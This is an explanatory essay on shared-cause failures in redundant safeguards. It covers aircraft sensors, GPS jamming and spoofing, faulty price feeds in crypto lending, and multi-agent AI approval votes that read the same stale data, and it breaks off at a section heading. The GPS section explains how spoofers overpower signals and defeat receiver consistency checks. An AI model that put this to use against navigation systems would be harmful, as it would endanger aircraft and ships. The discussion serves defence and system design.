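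The emergency procedure stops frozen sensors from forcing the aircraft's nose down. EASA (2012) instructed crews dealing with blocked sensors to keep one air data unit on and switch off the other two if the aircraft pitched down uncontrollably. The stall protection disengages when only one unit is left, so the crew need not know which sensor is right. The instruction seems to have applied only to aircraft with particular modifications, and two years later the Lufthansa crew found no suitable procedure in their handbook. Airbus issued one within five weeks of that incident, and EASA made it mandatory the next day.

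Of these repairs, only proper covering and an estimated airspeed keep an identified common cause from affecting the calculation at all, each for just one fault. The others make the shared failure less likely, easier to detect or less dangerous.

A new British investigation may add to this. MiGFlug's *A Sensor Failure Stripped an A320’s Stall Protection*, an article on a commercial aviation blog, reports that an air data reference failed on a British Airways A320 near the end of a flight from Düsseldorf to London on 6 July 2026. The aircraft changed to alternate law, and the crew received two stall warnings and declared an emergency before landing safely. The Flight Safety Foundation gives the failure of two air data computers as an example of what causes that change. If two units failed in July, investigators will want to know whether they shared a cause, but the article gives no evidence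 that they did.

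## Satellite navigation as a hidden common dependency

An airline can fit pitot probes of different makes, but every satellite navigation receiver on an aircraft picks up signals from the same satellites. Many of the aircraft's systems take their position and time from those signals. Telephone networks, radio transmitters and power grids on the ground also use them to keep time.

### How a receiver finds its position and the time

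The American Global Positioning System (GPS) is the most widely used satellite navigation system. Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou work in much the same way. Each satellite broadcasts a repeating code, along with data about its orbit and clock. According to OPSGROUP's *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024), an extract from a report by a largely pilot-led working group, the receiver matches the incoming code against its own copy to measure how long the signal took to arrive. That gives the distance to the satellite:

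distance = speed of light × travel time

A receiver with a perfect clock could fix its position from three distances. But receivers have cheap clocks, and an error of one microsecond (a millionth of a second) changes every distance by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as a fourth unknown and uses a fourth satellite to solve for it. This correction also makes the receiver a very accurate clock, and many owners mount one on a roof and use it only for the time.

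The signals are easy to overpower. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, a CNN report, compares their strength to that of a couple of light bulbs, more than 20,000 kilometres away. Received power falls with the square of the distance. Leaving aside differences between antennas, a transmitter 100 kilometres from an aircraft can match a satellite at 20,200 kilometres with a tiny fraction of its power:

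(100 / 20,200)² ≈ 1/40,000

If the satellite transmits 50 watts, the nearby transmitter needs about a thousandth of a watt.

Jamming covers the real signal with noise, so the receiver can no longer determine its position. Spoofing replaces the real signal with a false one that the receiver accepts. Attackers commonly combine the two by first jamming the satellite signals, then broadcasting imitations slightly stronger than the noise. Most of the transmitters that affect airliners belong to military units trying to confuse drones, and in 2024 OPSGROUP found no evidence that anyone was deliberately targeting civil aircraft.

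Receivers have long used a check called RAIM to detect faulty satellites. The receiver calculates its position repeatedly, leaving out a different satellite each time. If one result fits the remaining signals much better than the others do, the satellite left out is probably faulty. This works like the vote among an aircraft's sensors, and a spoofer can defeat it in the same way. When all the signals come from one false transmitter, they are consistent with one another, so the check finds nothing wrong. In OPSGROUP's view, adding Galileo to GPS would help only briefly, because spoofers could adjust their equipment to imitate both.

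### One false signal in several aircraft systems

GPS is connected to at least 16 essential aircraft systems, according to the working group's full report, posted by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. A false signal can affect several of them at once.

| Function | What it takes from GPS | Possible effect of a false signal | Source that the signal does not reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Position | The map shifts and the aircraft turns off its route | Ground radio beacons |
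| Clock and text messages to controllers | Time | The date jumps and ground computers reject messages | Voice radio |
| Look-ahead terrain warning | Position and altitude | A false order to pull up | Radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground |
| Position broadcast to others (ADS-B) | Position | The aircraft appears in the wrong place | Radar |

The right-hand column makes the situation look better than it is, because a false position can also stop an aircraft from using a correct source. Its navigation computer stores the locations of ground beacons and ignores any that are too far away to be useful. In August 2024 spoofers began giving many aircraft near Cyprus the position of Amman airport in Jordan, about 400 kilometres from Larnaca airport in Cyprus. A computer that accepted this position could reject a nearby Cypriot beacon as too distant. Some computers also use the present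 position to choose which beacons to tune to, so they may never receive the signal that would reveal the error.

Pilots learn to obey terrain warnings at once, since hesitating over a real one could kill everyone aboard. The basic warning system relies on the radio altimeter and is immune to GPS spoofing. The enhanced version looks further ahead by comparing the aircraft's position and altitude with a terrain database, and spoofing can cause false warnings that continue long after the aircraft has left the affected area. Deselecting GPS in the navigation computer does not disconnect the receiver from the other systems, although many crews believed it would protect the enhanced version.

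A second receiver does not help if it picks up the same false signal. Emergency beacons on aircraft contain their own GPS receivers, and in 2024 several transmitted false locations. Rescuers could still find the true locations, because the Cospas-Sarsat satellite system also calculates a beacon's location from the time and frequency at which its signal arrives.

When aircraft can no longer navigate, controllers can use radar to direct them. One control centre received 2,021 reports of jamming or spoofing in the first seven months of 2024, and in 382 of those cases the aircraft needed such directions. The rest evidently managed without them, but all the aircraft in an affected area may need help at the same time, from the same few controllers. The centre also recorded 36 terrain warnings and eight uncoordinated climbs due to spoofing. An uncoordinated climb may take an aircraft into the path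 of another.

### When an inertial system stops being independent

An inertial reference system measures acceleration and rotation. Starting from a known position, it adds up these measurements to calculate where the aircraft is. It needs no outside signal in flight, so neither jamming nor spoofing affects it. However, small measurement errors accumulate. If the calculated position drifts by one nautical mile an hour, it will be off by eight nautical miles after eight hours.

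Satellite positions can remove this drift, and many inertial systems built since about 2010 use them for that purpose. A simple version of the correction is

new position = inertial position + k × (satellite position − inertial position)

where k is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each correction moves the result. Suppose that k is 0.1 and the false satellite position is always 50 kilometres east of the true one. The first correction moves the inertial position 5 kilometres east. After ten corrections the error is

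50 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 33 kilometres

The motion sensors are still working correctly, but their output now contains the spoofer's error. A real system would probably reject a sudden jump of 50 kilometres. It would have more trouble detecting a false position that started at the true one and moved away slowly, because each step could look like ordinary drift.

These hybrid systems also calculate a purely inertial position, which stays independent. But the navigation computer usually selects the hybrid position because it is normally more accurate. A spoofed receiver can also report that its data are high quality. Even an older system with no satellite input can start from a false position if the crew align it on the ground using a spoofed receiver.

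The effects of spoofing may continue after an aircraft leaves the affected area. A receiver stores each satellite's orbital data with an expiry time. If a spoofer sends false data dated several hours ahead, the receiver may keep them after the real signals return. Its position can then look correct until the satellites with false stored orbits rise above the horizon. OPSGROUP's working group called this a plausible explanation for the erratic track of a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024, which met spoofing early on and had trouble for the rest of the journey, but it has not been established as the cause. Only a full reset reliably clears the false data.

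### The timing error of 26 January 2016

The satellites can also transmit a wrong value themselves. GPS keeps its own continuous time, while Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of legal time, includes occasional leap seconds. The satellites broadcast a correction so that receivers can convert between the two:

correction = leap seconds + A₀ + A₁ × (present time − reference time)

A₀ is a small offset and A₁ is the rate at which it changes.

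On 25 January 2016 the US Air Force retired SVN 23, the oldest GPS satellite. *SVN 23* (Curry, 2016) explains that ground software used the oldest satellite to determine a reference week. Operators had left SVN 23 on the software's list, so the software defaulted to the start of GPS time, in January 1980, and calculated a wrong A₀ of −13.7 microseconds.

*GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly*, by Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues, gives the reference date of the flawed data as 11 May 2014. The two dates are compatible because the message has room for only 256 week numbers. Week 0 therefore recurs every 256 weeks, and its seventh recurrence after January 1980 fell on 11 May 2014. Receivers that applied A₁ over the 625 days since then were off by 13.0 microseconds, and those that ignored it were off by 13.7 microseconds.

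The error did not affect anyone's position, even though light travels about 4 kilometres in 13 microseconds, because receivers calculate position from GPS time without converting it to UTC. It disrupted equipment that needed UTC. Fifteen satellites, half of those available, broadcast the flawed data at some point between 23:26 UTC on 25 January and 13:11 the next day. The operators had no alarm for such an error and learned of it from users. According to the Air Force statement that Curry reproduces, they verified the problem at 07:49 UTC, more than eight hours after it began. They also ruled out jamming and spoofing.

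Curry's company, Chronos Technology, supports timing equipment for telecommunications firms. One customer's fixed-line network in the UK generated nearly 2,000 alarms, and another's global network nearly 2,500. About 40 parts of the global network had no backup source and went into holdover, keeping time with a local oscillator. A UK mobile operator with rubidium atomic clocks and a second time source reported no adverse effect.

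The BBC confirmed in *UK radio disturbance caused by satellite network bug* that the error also disturbed its digital radio broadcasts. Digital radio transmitters in a network share a frequency, and Radio World's *GPS anomalies caused problems for DAB around the UK* explains that they synchronise by locking on to GPS. Transmitters that were all wrong by the same 13 microseconds would have stayed synchronised, so the trouble probably arose because some receivers used the flawed correction and others did not, leaving neighbouring transmitters out of step.

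The opposite holds for anyone trying to detect the error by comparing clocks. Lombardi (2016), in *2016 Report on GPS Time Transfer Activities at NIST*, describes data from about 80 receivers monitored by the US standards laboratory. Only about 10 escaped the error. A comparison between two receivers showed it only when one was wrong and the other was right. For a pair chosen at random, the chance of that was

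2 × (70/80) × (10/79) ≈ 22 per cent

In about three-quarters of pairs, both clocks were wrong and appeared to agree.

Accounts of the damage vary. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, lists public-safety radios and aviation ground systems in the United States among the equipment affected (*US Govt*, 2016). In the power industry, NASPI's *An update on recent GPS timing issues* (2016) reported only alarms for lost synchronisation, with no significant effect on operations. Kovach and colleagues judged that most GPS users had noticed nothing, while a small but valuable group had been clearly affected.

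The flawed data should have been easy to reject. Correction data are normally valid for six days, and this set had expired almost two years before the satellites sent it. Receivers that checked the date were unaffected. Throughout the incident, every user on Earth could also receive a valid correction from at least one satellite.

### Interference from 2024 to 2026

OPSGROUP counted about 300 spoofed flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day in August. Spoofing affected 41,000 flights between 15 July and 15 August, or about 1,300 a day. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), a paper from the association of air traffic control providers, cites the same working group for more than 3,000 incidents a day in August. That figure includes jamming but is still hard to reconcile with the flight counts, so the lower figure seems safer for spoofing.

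In April 2026 Hunt reported that GPS interference was affecting about 900 flights a day, citing the founder of SkAI Data Services, which had also supplied the 2024 estimates. This suggests a fall since the summer of 2024, though the two figures may not count the same events. However, reports to IATA, the airlines' trade association, rose by 67 per cent for jamming and 193 per cent for spoofing between 2023 and 2025, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*.

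Trends also differ between neighbouring countries. Latvia recorded 26 cases of interference in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025, but its 379 cases in the first four months of 2026 were 5 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026). Finland's monthly rate rose, with 421 reports in the first two months of 2026 against 1,704 in all of 2025, according to Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija* (2026), a summary of CNN's reporting.

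Ships and aircraft can receive the same false signal. Russian forces used a disused oil rig in the Black Sea to spoof ships, and airliners overhead picked up the transmissions. OPSGROUP reports that spoofing in the area fell significantly after Ukraine destroyed the rig in August 2024.

Interference has contributed to at least one fatal accident, the crash of an Azerbaijan Airlines aircraft in Kazakhstan on 25 December 2024, which killed 38 people. According to Mondo, a report the following February confirmed that the pilots had lost GPS and received "pull up" warnings while trying to land in fog. Interference prevented a landing at the planned airport but was not the primary cause of the crash. Russian president Vladimir Putin later acknowledged that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near the aircraft. The interference may have done most of its harm by keeping the aircraft in dangerous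 airspace for longer.

The overall accident record shows no obvious effect. IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, a slightly lower rate than in 2024. With so few accidents, though, the rate would barely reflect a hazard that mostly causes near misses and extra work. The Latvian authorities say flights remain safe because aircraft have several ways to navigate. This claim is reasonable as long as the false signal does not corrupt the alternatives or cause the computer to reject them.

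### Which defence stops which fault

| Defence | Jamming | Spoofing | The satellite operator's own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal authentication | No | Stops forged messages, but not necessarily delayed copies of real ones | No |
| Inertial navigation | Yes, until it drifts too far | Yes, if satellite positions do not correct it | Yes for position, no for time |
| Ground-based radio timing | Yes, unless someone also jams it | Yes, if equipment switches to it | Yes, if its clocks do not follow the satellites |
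| Plausibility checks | No | Only if the false signal looks wrong | Only if the wrong value looks wrong |

Signal authentication adds a digital signature to a satellite's message, which receivers can verify but not forge because only the operator has the secret key. Galileo already offers civilian users such a service, which prevents a spoofer from inventing orbital data or a date. But a receiver measures distance from a signal's arrival time. An attacker who records a signed message and rebroadcasts it a microsecond late adds 300 metres to the measured distance without altering the signature.

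If authentication works, the receiver rejects the false signal, but the real one may still be jammed. Even so, this is a considerable improvement. The US National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2024) considers jamming a relatively small risk for most business aircraft, because they can fall back on inertial and other equipment. It considers spoofing a much greater risk, because the aircraft continues to treat the false data as valid.

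Authentication would not have prevented the 2016 error. The real operators sent the wrong correction through real satellites, so it would have carried a valid signature.

Inertial navigation would not have helped then either, because it does not supply the time of day. It could have helped on 1 April 2014, when, according to Curry, every GLONASS satellite broadcast corrupt data for 11 hours and caused huge position errors. For timing, the closest equivalent to inertial navigation is a good local clock. An oscillator that runs fast by one part in ten billion gains about 5 microseconds over the nearly 14 hours of the 2016 incident, and one ten times more accurate gains half a microsecond. As with a hybrid inertial system, the clock is independent only while the satellites are not correcting it, so the equipment must disconnect the clock from a bad signal before the signal has shifted its time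 far.

eLoran, the best-known ground-based alternative for timing, uses powerful low-frequency transmitters. Curry's measurements show that the British eLoran signal was unaffected by the 2016 GPS fault. Divis (2016) notes in *GPS Glitch Caused Outages, Fueled Arguments for Backup* that Europe had switched off most of its Loran transmitters less than a month before the fault. Curry also recommends sending time through cables or using a second satellite system. Jamming doesn't affect time sent through cables, but several of his customers took their backup time from another telecommunications company, which could have passed on the same error if it used GPS. A second satellite system would have exposed the 2016 fault, but a spoofer can imitate both.

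Plausibility checks are the cheapest of these defences, and in 2016 the date check was enough. Kovach and colleagues point out that it would have failed if the wrong correction had carried a current date. On aircraft, a check could compare the satellite speed with the airspeed, much as an estimated airspeed can expose a blocked pitot probe. OPSGROUP shows the display of a spoofed A320 that gave a ground speed of zero in cruise. At an airspeed of 450 knots, that reading would require a 450-knot headwind. Boeing (2026) also lists abnormal differences between ground speed and airspeed among the effects that operators have observed. The check would miss a false track that moved at a realistic speed, and OPSGROUP has already seen spoofed positions that follow realistic paths.

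## Automated trading and lending on a false price or report

Programs that trade or lend on a false price can move the market that supplies their next price, whereas a receiver that accepts a false satellite signal does not move the satellites.

### The false Associated Press tweet of 23 April 2013

At 1:07 p.m. in New York on 23 April 2013, someone who had broken into the Associated Press's Twitter account posted: "Breaking: Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." The main US share indexes fell about 1 per cent within minutes. KQED (2013) cites a Reuters estimate that the S&P 500 companies lost $136.5 billion in value. AP and the White House quickly denied the report. According to The Trade's *Don't make a hash of it!*, the Dow Jones index fell 145 points and returned to its earlier level about four minutes later.

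WatersTechnology's *Post ‘Hash Crash,’ Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues* gives a lower loss of $121 billion. Both figures include the fall in value of every share in the index, even those nobody sold. Traders who sold near the bottom lost money to the people who bought from them, but most other shareholders had no lasting loss.

It is unclear how much of the selling was automatic. The Press Herald reported that most of the sellers were computers, and quoted a well-known critic of high-speed trading who said that people would not have reacted in this way. The main evidence is the speed of the selling, but accounts of the timing differ. *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic* (Gambini, 2015) describes losses in the seconds after the tweet, while a trader's charts in *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)* show the selling starting about two minutes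 after it. Two minutes is very slow for a program reading headlines, and long enough for people to read the tweet and sell.

Programs may have waited for the tweet to spread before selling, since users retweeted it 4,000 times in less than five minutes. The tweet would then have been a shared input. Programs may also have sold because prices were falling, without reading any news, in which case the fall was partly a cascade. Privacy International's *False tweet sparks market crash via automated trading* notes that the exact workings of the algorithms are unknown, so it is also unknown how much of the selling happened in each way.

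Oil prices and bond yields also dropped in response to the same tweet, so those drops gave traders no independent evidence of an attack.

Less than a year earlier, the futurist Jamais Cascio had predicted that hackers would crash a market with a fake news story and retweeting bots (Gandel, 2013, *Tweet Retreat*). Gambini quotes the media scholar Tero Karppi, who expected "unpredictable consequences" from systems that act on Twitter faster than people can respond. That concern is reasonable, and it extends to traders whose different language models may share errors. But the events of 2013 are weak evidence for it because the tweet fooled people as well.

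### How a lending program uses a price feed

Programs such as Aave and Compound lend cryptocurrency to anyone who deposits collateral worth more than the loan. They run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The programs cannot observe outside markets, so they rely on a price feed, or oracle, which writes prices to the blockchain.

If the collateral's value falls too close to the debt, the program lets outsiders repay part of the loan and take some of the collateral at a discount. This forced sale, or liquidation, should repay the lenders before the collateral is worth less than the debt. According to BitPush, an outsider on Compound may repay up to half of the borrower's debt.

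Suppose that 100 tokens, each trading at $1, secure a debt of $80, and that the program permits a forced sale once the collateral is worth less than $88. The feed then reads $0.65, although the token still trades at $1 elsewhere. The program calculates that the collateral is worth $65 and permits the sale. If an outsider repays $40 and receives collateral worth 8 per cent more than that at the feed's price, the outsider takes

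40 × 1.08 / 0.65 ≈ 66.5 tokens

The outsider has paid $40 for tokens that sell for $66.50 elsewhere. The borrower has 33.5 tokens left and still owes $40, so abandoning the loan is cheaper than repaying it. If the borrower does that, the lenders lose about $6.50, and the false price has caused the kind of bad debt that forced sales are meant to prevent.

### The Compound liquidations of November 2020

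On Compound, the error was in the price of the debt. Many users had borrowed dai, a stablecoin (a token meant to stay close to $1). On 26 November 2020, dai reached $1.30 on Coinbase Pro, the exchange that supplied Compound's prices, although Tally reports that it never rose above $1.05 in the wider market. A user who owed 100 dai could therefore appear to owe $130.

Outsiders liquidated $88.4 million of collateral on Compound and another $8 million on a second platform, dYdX, according to The Block's *DAI price increase led to a massive $88 million worth of liquidations* (2020). Compound's founder said 124 users were affected.

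As a safeguard, Compound checked the Coinbase price against a time-averaged price from Uniswap, an exchange that runs on a blockchain, and allowed a difference of 20 per cent. For $1.30 to pass, the Uniswap average had to be at least $1.08. BitPush reports that dai also jumped on Uniswap, which would explain how the price passed but is hard to reconcile with Tally's ceiling of $1.05. With an average of $1.05, the check would still have accepted a price as high as $1.26.

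Nobody seems to have settled why the price rose. Discussion slides on the website of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, suggest deliberate manipulation and a temporary fall in bitcoin as possible causes.

Compound's users, who vote on changes to the program, rejected a first compensation plan but approved another, *Distribute DAI to Users Affected in the DAI Liquidations*, in September 2021. Outsiders had repaid 85.2 million dai of the affected users' debt. The plan used the program's reserves to refund the 8 per cent penalty on that sum, about 6.8 million dai.

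For the largest account, this covered nearly the whole loss. Outsiders had repaid 46.2 million dai of its debt and taken 49.8 million dai of its collateral. Because both were in dai, the false price did not change how much collateral they received for each dai repaid. A borrower whose collateral was ether, another cryptocurrency, would have done worse. At a feed price of $1.30, an outsider could take $1.40 of ether for each dai repaid, when a dai cost no more than $1.05 elsewhere. The borrower would have lost about 35 cents per dai and got 8 cents back.

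### USDe on Binance in October 2025

USDe is a token that its issuer, Ethena, tries to keep at $1. Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, accepted it as collateral for leveraged trades, which are funded partly with borrowed money. On 10 October 2025 cryptocurrency prices fell sharply after President Trump announced a further 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Traders across the market lost a record $19 billion in leveraged positions, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026).

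The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy* reports that USDe fell to $0.65 on Binance while it traded at $0.99 on two blockchain exchanges. LlamaRisk's *When Pricing Breaks* (2025) compares several price sources. LlamaRisk has an interest in the comparison because it advises Aave and promotes its own price feed, but the differences between the sources are large. The last two columns apply the prices to the loan of $80 against 100 tokens.

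| Price source | Largest deviation | Value of 100 tokens | Forced sale below $88? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance's own market | 35% | $65 | Yes |
| Pyth, a price-feed network | 4.3% | $95.70 | No |
| Chainlink, a price-feed network | 0.65% | $99.35 | No |
| Aave, which used the price of USDT, another stablecoin | None | About $100 | No |

Binance's collateral prices came largely from its own market. Binance (2025) published the price formula for BNSOL, a token that represents a deposit of the cryptocurrency SOL. The formula gave a 30 per cent weight to BNSOL's price in trades against USDT, and 70 per cent to its price in trades against SOL, multiplied by SOL's price in USDT. All of these trades took place on Binance. For USDe, which the announcement does not cover, LlamaRisk inferred a similar design from Binance's index data. In a later report, summarised by MEXC, Binance conceded that the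 index gave too much weight to its own order books.

Two competing exchanges, Bybit and MEXC, used Binance's price in their own calculations, according to LlamaRisk. The error therefore affected their customers even if they did not trade on Binance.

The $0.65 price came from real trades, so a digital signature on the data would not have revealed a problem. But it was wrong as an estimate of what USDe was worth. The best evidence is that in the seven hours after the crash, holders withdrew $1.24 billion of USDe from Binance and exchanged about $894 million of it with Ethena at face value.

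Binance paid about $283 million to customers who had lost positions because the tokens USDe, BNSOL and WBETH were mispriced. The payment covered the difference between the price at which Binance had closed a position and the market price at midnight UTC, according to CoinGape's *Binance to Compensate Users After Ethena’s USDe Depeg During Crypto Market Crash*. Two days later, Binance offered another $300 million to users and $100 million in loans to institutions, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025).

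Binance had already announced on 6 October that it would change the formula for BNSOL and WBETH to value them at their redemption rates. After the crash, it brought the change forward to 14:00 UTC on 11 October, about 16 hours after the mispricing began.

### Forced sales that make a false price partly true

A false price can lower the real one by triggering sales. Suppose that a feed reading $0.65 forces the sale of 10 million tokens, and that each million sold lowers the price everywhere by 2 cents. The real price falls from $1.00 to $0.80. A second, independent feed would now value the 100 tokens in the example at $80, which is also below $88, so the borrower loses them whichever feed the program uses. The first feed still reads $0.65, but its error has shrunk from 35 cents to 15 because the real price fell. An independent source therefore has to expose such an error before the sales bring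 the two prices together.

How far this goes depends on how many sales each sale causes. If every dollar of forced sales leads to another r dollars, and r is below 1, the total is

total sales = first sales / (1 − r)

The total is twice the first sales when r = 0.5 and ten times the first sales when r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the selling continues until the collateral or the buyers run out. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) classes the October 2025 crash as subcritical, meaning r was below 1. This classification rests on a single crash because the detailed trading records begin only in May 2025.

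Binance says the mispricing on its exchange did not cause the wider crash. In a statement reproduced in Deep News' *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* (2025), the exchange put the market's low point at 21:20 to 21:21 UTC and the severe mispricing after 21:36. It later said that about 75 per cent of the day's liquidations had already happened by then. If these times are right, the tariff news and heavy borrowing explain the first fall.

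The wrong prices may still have had a smaller effect afterwards. According to AMBCrypto, Binance accepts that they contributed to some liquidations. The Defiant describes the same loop, in which lower collateral values forced customers out of their positions and the resulting sales hit a market that was already collapsing. Galaxy's *Crypto's Most Violent Flash Crash Yet* reports that once such sales had begun, WBETH fell 80 per cent below its proper value in less than two minutes.

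Customers with spare money might also have been unable to protect their positions by adding it as collateral. Cryptonewz (2026) reports that transfers between accounts on Binance slowed from 21:18 to 21:51, a period that included the first 15 minutes of the mispricing.

### Medians and price bounds

Taking the median price across exchanges works well against an error on one of them. If Binance's price is wrongly $0.65 and two other exchanges show $0.99, the median is $0.99. But if the feed also includes two exchanges that copy Binance's price, the five values are $0.65, $0.65, $0.65, $0.99 and $0.99, and the median is $0.65. The three wrong prices outvote the two correct ones, as two frozen vanes can outvote a working one.

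*Signals and Spoils* (2026) lists 31 computers behind Chainlink's price of ether on the Ethereum blockchain, but having that many gives little protection against a false price if most of them take their prices from one exchange.

A bound rejects prices that are too far from some reference. Compound's 20 per cent bound was too loose, but a tight bound can also fail, as one of Aave's did in March 2026. Aave limits the price of wstETH, a token that represents deposited ether, and two settings in the limit did not match. The limit itself therefore caused the shared feed to give an exchange rate of about 1.194 when the market rate was 1.228. Coinlive reports that this error of less than 3 per cent led to the liquidation of about $26 million belonging to 34 accounts. Chaos Labs, the risk firm that operated the feed, accepted responsibility in its *Post-Mortem*.

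Binance has added a minimum price for USDe to its index. This would stop a repeat of October 2025, but if Ethena ran out of money, the index would still value worthless collateral at the minimum price.

### Why a slow feed is slow in a true crash

A time average gives the newest price only a small weight. After the crash LlamaRisk proposed one for Aave, in LlamaRisk's *[ARFC] Ethena USDe Risk Oracle and Automated Freeze Guardian* (2025), for use when USDe showed signs of trouble. A simple version is

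new feed price = old feed price + α × (market price − old feed price)

If the market price drops from $1 to $0.65 and stays there, the feed reads 0.65 + 0.35 × (1 − α)ⁿ after n updates, where α is the weight each update gives to the current market price. LlamaRisk's tests on past data favoured an α between 0.05 and 0.1.

| α | Updates until the feed falls below $0.88 |
|---|---|
| 1 (no averaging) | 1 |
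| 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 9 |

With α = 0.05 and one update a minute, a false price that lasts eight minutes does not harm the borrower in the example. The mispricing on Binance lasted about 40 minutes. To protect the borrower from a false price of $0.65 for that long, the feed would have to update only about once every five minutes.

The table would be the same for a real crash, because for the first 40 minutes the feed receives the same prices as it would during a temporary error. In a real crash, though, the collateral is worth only $65 against a debt of $80 during that time, and nobody can force a sale. Lenders can protect themselves by requiring more collateral from the start, and *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) notes that time-averaged feeds usually require this. All borrowers must then post the extra collateral, even when there is no crash.

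Much shorter delays matter too. On 10 October 2025, some of Aave's price feeds ran five blocks late, or about a minute. Chaos Labs (2025) found that Aave's price for one token was by then 45 per cent away from the value waiting to replace it, and its price for another was 32 per cent away. These gaps came from real market moves.

Aave prices USDe as if it were USDT, which is the extreme case of a slow feed because it ignores USDe's market price. This spared borrowers in October. But if USDe really collapsed to $0.65, anyone could buy a token at that price, deposit it as if it were worth $1, and borrow up to 94 cents against it, for a profit of up to 29 cents. LlamaRisk calculated that Aave's limits allowed about $5.5 billion of such loans on USDe and related tokens.

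Checking Ethena's redemptions eases this trade-off more than any choice of α, because they show whether holders can still get their dollar and do not depend on Binance's order book. LlamaRisk's proposal would keep the price near $1 while redemptions work and the reserves are sufficient, and move it towards the market price if redemptions stall. Its weak point is the reserve reports, which appeared only every seven days, so a loss could go unreported for most of a week.

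### Halting the market or the loans

A halt gives people time to find out what is true. After the 2013 tweet, a ten-minute pause would have been enough, because AP and the White House denied the story well within that time. But a solvency scare can take days to resolve, and a halt on one exchange doesn't stop prices from falling elsewhere. If a lending program stops all forced sales during a real crash, its lenders bear the growing losses.

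LlamaRisk suggested a narrower halt, in which Aave would automatically stop new loans against USDe if any one of several warning signs appeared, such as a stablecoin in Ethena's reserves trading below $0.99. Borrowers could still repay, and forced sales could continue. The halt would keep people from borrowing against bad tokens and leaving Aave with them. It wouldn't change the value of anyone's collateral, so a false alarm would mostly delay some loans.

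A reply on Aave's forum to *[ARFC] Ethena USDe Risk Oracle and Automated Freeze Guardian* objected that the automatic freeze duplicated existing controls and would add fragility in the situations it was meant for. The objection has some merit if a single signal can trigger the whole freeze, because one faulty input could then stop lending against USDe and every token priced from it. Requiring two signals would prevent that, but it would delay the freeze if only one detected a real collapse.

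## AI agents that approve actions from the same evidence

Requiring two warning signals protects a lending program only if one fault cannot set off both. Votes among AI agents have the same weakness. An agent here is a program in which a language model reads information, chooses an action and carries it out through other software. According to *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026), agents increasingly delete database copies, change network rules and grant emergency access, and designers commonly require several agents to approve such an action first.

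*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a design for business software, makes the usual assumption that separate runs of one model, started with different random seeds, err independently. But the seeds affect only how the model reasons, so varying them cannot correct a wrong figure that every run reads.

### A busy database replica that appears idle

In He and Yu's example, an agent proposes to delete a replica, a copy of a database that answers read requests to reduce the load on the main one. The safety rule allows this only if the replica is running no queries and is less than five seconds behind the main database. The replica is one second behind, but it is running three queries.

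Amazon's CloudWatch monitoring service reports no queries because its figure is stale. Network records correctly show connected clients, and the database engine's status page correctly shows transactions in progress. Three agents that read only the CloudWatch figure would all have good reason to approve the deletion.

Shared evidence can be a greater problem when an agent searches for things to act on, because the search also picks out cases where the evidence is wrong. Suppose an agent searches 1,000 replicas for idle ones. 20 really are idle, and the feed wrongly shows no queries for 1 per cent of the other 980. The agent will propose about 30 deletions, of which about 10 will be unsafe, even though the feed is correct for about 99 per cent of the replicas. Reviewers who consult the same feed will approve all 30.

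### The structural epistemic cut

He and Yu measure this weakness by counting root faults. A root fault is an original error, such as a stale feed, and its reach is the set of reviewers whose information depends on it. The structural epistemic cut, κ, is the smallest number of root faults whose combined reach includes a group able to approve the action:

κ = smallest |C| such that W ⊆ ⋃ D(c), over all faults c in C, for some W

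Here C is a set of root faults, |C| is the number of faults in C, D(c) is the set of reviewers that fault c can reach, and W is any group of reviewers just large enough to approve. Each reviewer also has a private fault that reaches no other reviewer, so κ is at most the number of approvals required.

Suppose an action passes when three of five reviewers, A to E, approve it, and κ is the smallest number of faults that can get an action wrongly approved. If A, B and C all read the same stale feed, that one fault can be enough even if D and E have perfect information, so κ = 1. If only A and B read the feed, a second fault has to mislead another reviewer, so κ = 2.

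Adding F and G while still requiring three approvals does not help. The feed still reaches A, B and C, and their three votes are still enough. κ cannot rise, because any set of faults that could produce three approvals before can still produce them, but it can fall. Suppose five reviewers each have a separate source, so κ = 3. If F and G then join and both read A's feed, that feed alone reaches three reviewers and κ drops to 1.

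Raising the threshold can help. If four of the original five reviewers must approve, the feed that A, B and C share is no longer enough to get an action approved, and κ = 2. But if all five read that feed, κ = 1 even when the vote must be unanimous. A higher threshold also blocks more safe proposals. If each reviewer independently rejects 4 per cent of them by mistake, a panel of five that must be unanimous will block about 18 per cent.

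The cut, meaning the smallest number of faults that can defeat the review, depends on which faults the designer lists. In an example from He and Yu, two reviewers query different interfaces and must both approve. The cut appears to be 2 until someone notices that both interfaces read the same database, which makes it 1 because a single database fault can mislead both reviewers.

He and Yu prove that an unsafe approval requires at least κ root faults if approving an unsafe action always counts as an error, every such error traces back to a listed fault, and the map of each fault's reach includes every agent it can affect. This minimum doesn't measure how likely the faults are. A vote with κ = 1 that relies on a feed wrong once in 10,000 decisions may well be safer than one with κ = 2 whose two feeds are each wrong once in 50. Even if those two feeds fail independently, both will be wrong once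 in 2,500 decisions.

### A simulation without language models

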